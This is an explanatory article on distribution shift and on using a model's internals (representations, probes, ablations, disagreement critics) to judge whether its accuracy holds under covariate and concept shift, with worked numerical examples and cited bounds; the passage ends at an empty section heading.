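# Using a model's internals to judge whether its predictions survive covariate and concept shift

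## The i.i.d. assumption, the kinds of shift, and what counts as a model's internals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. It matters because people usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held out from training, which measures performance only on the first kind of data. For example, a clinic that buys a classifier for retinal photographs gets the vendor's accuracy figure. The clinic needs to know the accuracy on its own patients and camera, but it generally lacks the confirmed diagnoses to measure it. This is why people look at a model's internals, meaning everything between input and output that an engineer can inspect. If the model processes the new photographs much as it processed the old ones, its accuracy may hold; if it doesn't, that may be a warning. Whether either inference is sound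 depends on what has changed.

### What a test accuracy guarantees

Let f be a trained model, x an input, y its label, and ℓ(f(x), y) a loss, which is a number for how bad the prediction f(x) is when the label is y. The model's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 − R(f). Computing the risk would require the whole distribution, which nobody has, so developers estimate it by setting aside some labelled examples and counting the mistakes on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

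The trick works under the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"): every example, past or future, comes independently from one fixed distribution. Each test example is then a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with probability R(f). An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the result of n tosses can stray from the truth:

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

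Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test examples, t is 0.0136, so measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 points of true accuracy with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the one-sided bound, which guards against error in only one direction, and arrives at roughly 15,000 examples for a margin of one point.

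The margin does not depend on the size of the model, the number of input variables or the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a simple rule. The formula holds only if developers fix the model before they look at the test set. If they test twenty fixed models on the same 10,000 examples and want all twenty margins to hold at once, the margin grows only to about 1.8 points. But the formula no longer applies if they adjust a model in response to its test score.

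D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the result as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A model can meet this contract and still do badly on a small group of inputs. The contract also doesn't cover most of the situations in which people deploy models, because the data there comes from a different distribution.

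### How the assumption fails

Developers rarely sample at random from the population they mean to serve. The same textbook's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a medical test whose developers had gathered a group of sick people and a group of healthy people. The groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption. A classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, and it would have done as well on a held-out part of the same sample, but sick and healthy people among real patients would not have differed so consistently in these other ways.

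D'Amour and colleagues recount a case of the same kind from dermatology, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence of cancer in the collected images, but it would be missing in the intended use, because the network would see each lesion before a doctor had marked it.

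Data also changes over time. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of spam, where the phishing schemes of 2023 differ from earlier ones and what people count as spam may have changed too. Moving to a new site changes the equipment and the population. Sometimes the model itself changes the data. If a lender refuses everyone the model scores low, it never learns which of them would have repaid, and its next dataset covers only approved applicants.

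Samples can be dependent even when the distribution doesn't change. Ten photographs of one patient carry less information than photographs of ten patients, so the n in Hoeffding's formula overstates the evidence. If some of that patient's photographs land in the training set and the rest in the test set, the score partly measures how well the model recognises the patient. *Position* (2025), which argues for using competitions to evaluate AI, presents such leakage as a difficult problem even for traditional evaluations. Tuning creates a less visible dependence. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that when a team modifies its model after seeing a holdout score, the model comes to depend on the holdout data, and that this has misled competitors on public leaderboards.

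Overusing a test set seems to do less harm than feared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews work in which researchers built new test sets for well-known benchmarks and reran the published models. Accuracy generally dropped, but little or none of the drop came from overuse of the old test sets, and the models that did best on the old sets also did best on the new ones. The drop more likely came from differences between the old and new examples, even though the new sets were meant to match the old.

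More test data of the old kind does nothing for any of the shifts in distribution. The interval shrinks obligingly around the wrong number.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

Call the distribution on which developers trained and validated a model the source, and the one on which people use it the target. Either can be split into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

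In the factorization p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In p(y)p(x|y), p(y) gives the class frequencies and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. Each kind of shift is defined by which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

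Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input should now get a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of job titles, diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region. Some sources, including *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term only for cases in which p(x) stays fixed. The wider sense, in which p(x) may change too, fits practice better because a new site rarely differs in only one way.

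Label shift is a change in p(y) with p(x|y) unchanged. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier used during a pandemic that makes a viral pneumonia more common but doesn't change how infected lungs look. According to Moreo, covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the label, and label shift suits those in which the label causes the inputs, as the disease does in this example.

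These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so when pneumonia becomes more common, a faint shadow that could be either pneumonia or nothing is more often pneumonia. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x) wherever the classes look alike. This makes it a concept shift in the wider sense, but a simple one, because a few class frequencies determine the whole change. Raschka notes that, conversely, a change in p(x) or p(y|x) usually changes p(y) as well. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies an assumption broad enough to include both covariate and label shift, partly because critics have found each too narrow for common tasks.

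The terms "temporal", "geographic" and "subgroup" shift describe where a change came from. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes treat this as mostly separate from which factor changed, and the passage of a year can indeed change any of the factors. The kind of data is still a clue to which shift to expect. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift predominates in computer vision, where people label the same image consistently, while changes in p(y|x) predominate in tabular data, where variables that influence the outcome are missing. For example, if income predicts default differently in two states because of an unrecorded difference in employment law, identical rows will have different outcomes.

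### One model, two groups

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions on inputs from two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the source data, and the model is 95% accurate on it. Group B makes up the other 20%, and the model is 70% accurate on it. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

Now the mix changes to 30% A and 70% B, while the data within each group and the labelling stay the same. Accuracy becomes 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5%. This is covariate shift, and it is the easy case because anyone who knows the two accuracies from the source data and can count the groups in the target data can predict the 77.5% without new labels.

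Suppose instead that, in the 80/20 mix, 30% of the labels in group B flip at random, perhaps because some unrecorded variable has begun to matter. The model was right on 70% of group B, and it stays right on the 70% of those cases whose labels did not flip (0.7 × 70 = 49 points). It also becomes right on the 30% of its former errors whose labels did flip (0.3 × 30 = 9 points). Accuracy on B falls to 58%, and total accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 58 = 87.6%. Describing this case requires treating the label as random given the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does this so that its theory can cover label noise and hidden causes.

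| Situation | Share of group B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 20% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| The mix changes | 70% | 95% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 30% of B's labels flip | 20% | 95% | 58% | 87.6% |
| Both changes | 70% | 95% | 58% | 69.1% |

The flipped labels do less harm here than the changed mix, but they are much harder to notice. The model's weights and the input distribution are unchanged, so everything the model computes from the inputs, including its confidence, has the same distribution as before. Pure concept shift of this kind therefore can't be detected without labels. Retraining would not help either, because random flips at a rate below one half never change which answer is more likely. The best possible predictor for group B is the same as before, but it is correct less often.

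The two changes cause drops of 12.5 and 2.4 points separately but 20.9 points together, as the last row shows, because the flips then affect a group that makes up most of the data. Splitting a real drop into a covariate part and a concept part therefore requires a rule for assigning the overlap, as well as some target labels.

Those labels tend to be scarce. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: experts have limited time for labelling, nobody can observe some outcomes (what would have happened under the other treatment), and other outcomes arrive long after the prediction (whether a released prisoner reoffends).

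### Equal on the source, different on the target

So far we have treated the model as fixed, but the same training procedure could have produced many different models. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with nearly equal risk on held-out source data. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data, because source accuracy may not be enough to separate the good ones from the bad.

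Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, however much of it there is. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. The fitted values of β and D show that the two models are different, and a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can say which one to believe.

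That is the case for looking inside a model, in miniature. (It is also a fair picture of the limits. The parameters showed that the models differed, while the choice between them needed knowledge from outside.)

The same thing happens in networks whose parameters have no such convenient meaning. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary ImageNet test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary images was of little or no use for predicting its rank on the pixelated ones.

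The seeds don't explain the fall in average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, because accuracy fell in every copy. Underspecification explains the spread around the new average. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings, the copies had nearly the same accuracy (25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points), but two copies picked at random gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet images of the same classes.

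In a starker case from medical genomics, the same authors built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. The predictors used different selections of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. The rank correlation between their accuracy on that population and their accuracy on a "non-British" group was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

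Underspecification differs from the surgical ink example. In the ink example, any predictor that is optimal on the source data has to use the ink, so good source performance conflicts with good behaviour in the clinic. In an underspecified problem, a model that transfers well may exist with no loss of source accuracy, but the procedure doesn't favour it.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and compared source with target accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. On some pairs, models with almost identical source accuracy had very different target accuracies. On others, the two accuracies rose together linearly, and on others there was no clear pattern, or every model failed on the target. They never found a pair on which better source accuracy systematically went with worse target accuracy.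 Among the measures they computed on source data alone, source accuracy was the best single predictor of target accuracy, so an internal measurement is useful only if it adds information about target accuracy that source accuracy doesn't provide.

### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The first layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), the second h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which stay fixed after training. The values in h are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. Engineers also inspect gradients, which measure how much an output or a loss would change if a weight or activation changed slightly.

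A layer's representation of an input is the vector of all its activations for that input. Without further specification, "representation" means the last one before the output layer, which converts it into one score per class. In ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 entries and the ImageNet output layer produces 1,000 scores, so the representation can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. Representations can therefore reflect a shift that doesn't show in the outputs, but some of the shifts they reflect may make no difference to the predictions.

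Language models and many newer image models also use attention. The model holds a vector for each piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image. An attention head compares the vector at one position with those at other positions, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The table of weights is called the attention pattern. It shows where a head draws information from, but a large weight on a word is weak evidence that the word influenced the answer, because the information taken from it may be close to zero or later layers may not use it.

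Researchers use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the model, collect its representations of many inputs, and fit a linear classifier that predicts some property from them. In the two-group example, a probe could learn to tell A from B. If it succeeds on fresh inputs, the representation holds that information in an easily readable form, and the probe can estimate the new mix of groups from unlabelled data. The probe's success does not show that the model uses the distinction.

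Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component, or replaces its activity with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. The average is often safer than zero, because setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence about the component's normal role. If ablating the components that respond to surgical ink sharply lowers a skin classifier's accuracy, the classifier depended on the ink.

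A circuit is the subgraph of a network's components and connections that carries most of the effect on a given behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. The result holds for the inputs they tested, but the network may route unfamiliar inputs through other components.

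## What can be concluded without labels from the new distribution

Flipping the labels in group B did not change anything the model computes. More generally, no measurement of a model's internals changes when only p(y|x) changes, and the proof is short.

Let m(x) be any measurement of the model's internals on an input x, whether one activation, an attention pattern or every number the network computes. Since the weights are fixed, the distribution of m(x) depends only on the input distribution p(x). If two new distributions have the same p(x) but different p(y|x), the measurements have the same distribution on both, but the model's accuracy can differ. Any formula that estimates accuracy from these measurements gives the same estimate for both, apart from sampling noise. If the accuracies differ, that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

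An accuracy estimate made without labels can be far off. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 90% accurate on one target, and a second target has the same inputs but every label reversed, so the classifier is 10% accurate there. An estimate of 90% is right for the first target but 80 points too high for the second. Guessing 50% minimizes the worst-case error, but is still 40 points off for both. Collecting more unlabelled data or examining the network more closely doesn't help, because m may already include everything that can be observed without labels.

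The proof assumes that the weights hold no information about the target's labels, which is true if developers trained the model on source data alone. The proof also applies to loss gradients if an engineer computes them using the model's own answer as the label, because they are then functions of θ and x like any other reading. Computing them with the true label would require labels from the target distribution.

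### Every label-free estimate rests on an assumption about the shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the target input distribution pₜ(x) determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target distribution only if they leave a single possible pₜ(y|x). This holds even when both distributions are known perfectly.

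To prove this, suppose that the labels are 0 and 1 and that two candidates for pₜ(y|x) remain consistent with what is known. A classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes label 1 less likely, has a strictly higher error under the first candidate. What is known doesn't determine which error is the real one. Some other classifier might happen to have the same error under both candidates, but a method that works for every classifier needs enough information to work out the target's label probabilities, which are enough to build the best possible predictor.

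An assumption about the kind of shift can supply the missing information, but the wrong assumption gives the wrong answer. For example, a classifier might report pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the source data, half the patients have pneumonia. Shadows appear on 90% of their X-rays and on 30% of healthy patients' X-rays, so the classifier is 80% accurate and 60% of all X-rays show a shadow. At a new hospital, 78% of X-rays show a shadow.

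Under covariate shift, a shadow still means pneumonia 75% of the time, and a clear image still means health 87.5% of the time. Accuracy at the new hospital is then 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.8%. Under label shift, sick and healthy patients still produce shadows at the old rates of 90% and 30%, so the share π of sick patients must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78. This gives π = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The same unlabelled X-rays therefore imply that accuracy fell or that it rose, depending on which kind of shift is assumed.

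Garg and colleagues make this point with two bell curves and state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That claim is slightly too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. If the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves, the two errors are equal. Their conclusion that no single method works for all shifts still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

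Label shift allows more to be concluded without target labels than most other shifts do. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, recover the target's label distribution from its inputs and the labelled source data. Their method also covers continuous labels, but it requires every label in the target to occur in the source.

### Reweighting the source under covariate shift

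If p(y|x) stays the same, labelled source examples can stand in for labelled target examples once they have the right weights. Target risk is the average loss over the target distribution, and multiplying and dividing by pₛ(x) turns it into an average over the source:

Rₜ(f) = Σ pₜ(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ pₛ(x) p(y|x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

= Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

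The sums run over all inputs and labels. The derivation assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both distributions and that pₛ(x) is above zero wherever pₜ(x) is. The second assumption, called overlap, is needed because the derivation divides by pₛ(x).

For the changed mix in the two-group example, the weights are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for group A and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for group B. Weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.375 × 95 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 70 = 77.5%, which matches the direct calculation.

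Reweighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. Suppose each of n losses has the same variance σ². The weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ then has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while an ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With 800 examples from A and 200 from B, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so n_eff is about 390. With the weights and group counts fixed, Hoeffding's inequality holds with n_eff in place of n, so the 95% margin grows from 4.3 points to 6.9. The actual loss of precision is a little greater because the model's results vary more on group B, which carries most of the weight. The 1,000 source examples therefore estimate target accuracy about as precisely as 335 labelled target examples would.

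Two groups are an easy case. Suppose the inputs vary in d independent directions, each following a bell curve, and the target's curve is shifted s standard deviations from the source's in every direction. The average of w² is then exp(ds²), so n source examples give an n_eff of about n · exp(−ds²). With 20 directions and a shift of half a standard deviation in each, 1,000 examples give an n_eff of about 7. With 2,048 directions, the size of ResNet-50's representation, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each, a billion examples would give an n_eff of about one. Real activations are correlated, so they vary in far fewer independent directions, but anyone who reports a reweighted accuracy should still report n_eff with it.

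The usual way to estimate the weights is to train a domain classifier, which predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. If it trains on equal numbers of both and outputs an accurate probability d(x) that x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

A domain classifier can work on a model's representations as well as on raw inputs. This is useful because two cameras may produce very different pixels but similar representations. According to Garg and colleagues, the reweighting identity still holds with a representation h(x) in place of x if h(x) contains all the information in x that helps predict the label, the relation between h(x) and the label stays fixed, and the source covers the target's representations. A given network may not meet these conditions.

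### When the target contains new inputs

Suppose that 10% of the target inputs belong to a group C that never appeared in the source, while 27% belong to A and 63% to B. The weight for C would be 0.10/0, which is undefined, and there are no source examples to apply it to. Groups A and B contribute 0.27 × 95 + 0.63 × 70 = 69.8 points of accuracy. Group C contributes between 0 and 10 points, so total accuracy is between 69.8% and 79.8%.

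Assuming that p(y|x) hasn't changed doesn't help with C, because the source distribution doesn't define p(y|x) there, so any estimate for C has to be extrapolated. Rescaling the weights to average one is a common mistake, because it assigns C the average accuracy of the other groups. The model's internals can help find inputs like those in C and so show how wide the interval should be, but they can't narrow it without a further assumption.

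### The Ben-David bound

When overlap fails, an upper limit on the error may still be possible. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the classic one. Let H be a class of classifiers that contains the model f, such as all linear classifiers on a given representation. Let Dₛ(g, g′) and Dₜ(g, g′) be the probabilities that two classifiers g and g′ give different answers on a source input and on a target input. Leaving out sampling error, the bound is:

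Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + d + λ

- Rₛ(f) is the model's error on the source.
- d is the largest value of |Dₜ(g, g′) − Dₛ(g, g′)| over all pairs of classifiers in H. (It is half of what the literature calls the HΔH-divergence.)
- λ is the smallest value of Rₛ(g) + Rₜ(g) that any single classifier g in H can reach.

To prove the bound, let g* be the classifier that reaches λ. If f is wrong on a target input, then either g* is wrong there or f and g* disagree, so Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₜ(g*) + Dₜ(f, g*). Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most d. On the source, f and g* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Dₛ(f, g*) ≤ Rₛ(f) + Rₛ(g*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

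Labelled source data is enough to estimate Rₛ(f). The term d involves no labels, so unlabelled inputs from both distributions determine it in principle. However, finding the maximum over all pairs of classifiers is usually intractable. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally can't be estimated without target labels. The impossibility result reappears in this term. If the inputs stay the same and every yes-or-no label reverses, d is 0 but λ is 1, because a classifier that is right about the old label is wrong about the new one.

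Even when λ is zero, the bound tends to be loose. In the two-group example, if H contains two classifiers that disagree on all of group B and nowhere else, they disagree on 20% of the source and 70% of the target, so d is 0.5. The bound on the error is then at least 10% + 50% = 60%, although the actual error is 22.5%. If some classifier in H can separate source from target perfectly, d can reach 1 and the bound becomes useless. This happens often with real images.

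### Training a critic to disagree

The class H contains a great many classifiers, but a clinic only wants to know about the one it bought. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore keep f fixed. They define the disagreement discrepancy between f and another classifier g as

Δ(f, g) = Dₜ(f, g) − Dₛ(f, g)

If one true labelling rule y* applies to both distributions, then Rₜ(f) = Rₛ(f) + Δ(f, y*) exactly, because a model's error is its disagreement with the truth. Since y* is unknown on the target, Rosenfeld and Garg substitute a worst-case rival. They freeze the model and train a linear classifier, the critic, on its representations or its output scores. The training pushes the critic to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with f on target inputs. They repeat this from several starting points and keep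 the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Rₜ(f) ≤ R̂ₛ(f) + Δ̂(f, g) + √((nₛ + 4nₜ) ln(1/δ) / (2nₛnₜ))

Hats mark estimates from nₛ source and nₜ target examples. The method is called Dis². Its square-root term corrects for sampling error and adds 10.7 percentage points with 1,000 source examples, 1,000 target examples and δ = 0.01.

The bound assumes that Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), meaning that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that nobody chose the target's labels to make the model fail, and that earlier experiments found simple functions of a network's representations to be accurate even under large shifts. This is reasonable to assume for photographs of furniture, but it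 doesn't protect against concept shift, because using a single labeling rule y* already assumes that concept shift doesn't occur.

The assumption is least plausible for domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network if a domain classifier can separate source from target representations. Any critic g can be used as a domain classifier that guesses "target" when g disagrees with f and "source" otherwise. On an equal mix of source and target inputs, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ(f, g))/2. If the training has made every such classifier no better than chance, Δ(f, g) must be near zero for every critic, whether or not the model's answers are correct.

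The training loss can also introduce error, because the number of disagreements changes in jumps and gradient methods have to minimise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes the substitute in Dis² can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. On inputs somewhat more common in the target than in the source, the best critic should disagree with f, but the substitute may favour agreement. The estimated discrepancy is then too small, and the bound looks tighter than it should.

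The proposed remedy is the loss −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. It penalises agreement with the model without specifying how the critic should divide the remaining probability among the other classes. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, critics trained with this loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. For small values of δ, however, bounds from both losses failed more often than δ allows.

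### Discounting the overlap

Dis² also trains the critic to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, and these goals conflict where the two kinds of input overlap. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this conflict by multiplying each target example's disagreement loss by a domain classifier's probability that the example came from the target. Its bound has the same form as the Dis² bound but counts discrepancy only outside the overlap. The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy outside the overlap is at least as large as that of the true labels, and that the model's errors inside the overlap make up no larger a share of the target than of the source.

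The assumption about the overlap can fail under ordinary covariate shift. Both groups in the running example occur in both distributions, so a generous definition of the overlap includes every example and leaves no discrepancy outside it. The bound is then 10% plus the sampling correction, but the true error is 22.5% because the model makes most of its mistakes on group B, which has become more common. Mishra and Liu's practical method is safer than their theorem here. A domain classifier that recognised group B would give that group's target examples a weight of 0.78, so training would still push the critic to disagree on them.

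Mishra and Liu compared the methods on image benchmarks and a dataset of online comments. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, and the coverage, the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. For comparison, it includes a method by Garg and colleagues that estimates accuracy from the share of predictions above a confidence threshold.

| Method | Average gap, ordinary training | Coverage | Average gap, domain-adversarial training | Coverage |
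|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Dis² on representations | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Dis² on output scores | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| ODD on representations | 25.4 points | 99% | 16.6 points | 93% |
| ODD on output scores | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

A critic that uses the full representation can disagree in more ways than one that uses only the output scores, so its bound is safer but much looser. A bound that underestimates accuracy by 28 points on average may be adequate for deciding whether to run a labelled pilot, but it is too loose for choosing between two decent models. The confidence threshold's estimates are closer on average but too high in most cases. Domain-adversarial training lowers coverage for three of the four bounds, as expected from the argument about domain classifiers.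 These percentages describe a collection of benchmarks and can be read as probabilities for a new hospital only if its shift resembles those in the collection.

### Multiaccuracy under shift

Stavropoulos removes a different kind of slack. The Ben-David bound includes source error twice, once in Rₛ(f) and again inside λ. If the best classifier in H has 10% error and nothing shifts at all, then λ is 20% and a model as good as that classifier gets a bound of 30%. Stavropoulos replaces Rₛ(f) and the discrepancy with one quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

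SMAE(f) = the largest value over g in H of [Dₜ(f, g) − Rₛ(g)]

SMAE(f) is small if f stays close, on target inputs, to every classifier that did well on the source. Its definition uses only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The bound Rₜ(f) ≤ SMAE(f) + λ, where λ = Rₜ(g*) + Rₛ(g*), follows from applying the definition to g*: Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₜ(g*) + Dₜ(f, g*) ≤ Rₜ(g*) + Rₛ(g*) + SMAE(f).

In the example without a shift, a model trained to make SMAE(f) close to zero has a bound of about 20% instead of 30%. The improvement depends on that training, and the resulting predictor may have to choose some of its answers at random. Finding the worst g also takes a lot of computation. Stavropoulos proves that, even for a simple class of linear classifiers, the computation grows steeply with the number of input variables as the permitted error shrinks, at least for a broad family of algorithms that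 includes gradient descent. For a clinic whose network is already trained, this bound is so far better only in theory, and λ still cannot be measured.

### How a covariate shift becomes a concept shift inside a network

So far, x in p(y|x) has meant the whole input. Most of the methods above work on a representation z instead, and the same shift can be covariate shift in x but concept shift in z, or the reverse. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues treated the choice of representation as crucial to whether a classifier can transfer to a new domain.

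Suppose a network has to tell gulls from thrushes. Half the source photographs show gulls, 95% of them over water, and half show thrushes, 95% of them in woodland. In the target photographs, the species are still equally common, but only 60% of the gulls are over water and 60% of the thrushes are in woodland. A person can identify the bird from the whole photograph in either set, so p(y|x) is the same in both. Only p(x), the frequency of different photographs, has changed, so this is a pure covariate shift.

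Now suppose that the network's representation keeps only the background. In the source, water means a gull 95% of the time. In the target it means a gull 60% of the time, so p(y|z) has changed and accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. Meanwhile water appears in exactly half the photographs in both sets, so p(z) hasn't changed at all. In general,

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|z)

where the sum runs over the inputs x that share the representation z. A fixed p(y|x) guarantees a fixed p(y|z) only if the mix of inputs behind each z stays the same or if all of those inputs have the same label probabilities. A representation that discards the bird satisfies neither condition.

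Importance weights computed on the representation all equal 1, so they predict 95% accuracy. Weights computed on the whole photograph are 0.63 for birds in their usual surroundings and 8 for the others, and they give the correct accuracy of 60%. No critic that works from this representation can find a discrepancy, so Dis² would estimate the error at 5% plus the sampling correction, when it is actually 40%. The Ben-David bound holds, at 5% + 0 + 45% = 50%, but only because the effect of the shift is entirely contained in λ, which cannot be measured without labels from the new distribution.

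Real networks seldom discard this much, and earlier layers usually hold information that the last one lacks. An engineer can therefore compare source and target data at several layers, or use a separate network trained for another purpose. If an earlier layer shows a shift but the last one doesn't, the model may be ignoring an irrelevant change, such as a new camera, or it may have discarded information that now matters for the prediction. Telling which requires labels or domain knowledge.

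### Conditional forecasts

A model's internals can't show whether a concept shift has happened, but they can help predict how one would affect the model. If ablations and other tests show that the model relies on a feature F, an engineer can forecast that the model will fail if F's link to the label breaks. This forecast requires no target data, so the engineer can make it before deployment.

The forecast can be numerical. For example, a less extreme bird classifier might be 98% accurate when the background matches the species and 60% accurate when it doesn't. If q is the share of new photographs with a matching background, and the two accuracies stay the same on the new photographs, overall accuracy is 98q + 60(1 − q) percent. That gives 96.1% for q = 0.95 and 82.8% for q = 0.6. The two accuracies come from the model and the source data, but q has to come from someone who knows where the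 new photographs will be taken.

The 60% is the least reliable figure, because only about 50 of the 1,000 source photographs have a mismatched background, and Hoeffding's margin for 50 examples is 19 points. If no source photographs have a mismatched background, the engineer cannot estimate the figure by counting mistakes on them and has to intervene, for instance by pasting gulls into woodland or by replacing the activations that encode water. The result then depends on whether the edited case resembles a real one.

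This kind of forecast covers only the features someone thought to test. It also cannot cover changes in the relation caused by a variable the model never received, such as the unrecorded one that flipped 30% of group B's labels, because no feature inside the network corresponds to that variable.

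## Output-based estimates as the baseline to beat

Forecasting from a feature requires finding it, testing whether the model relies on it and guessing how often it will mislead. Cruder estimates of target accuracy need only the model's outputs, and most take a few lines of code. Internal measurements require access to the activations and usually more work, so they are worth using only if they beat these estimates or catch failures the estimates miss.

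### Source accuracy and the linear trend

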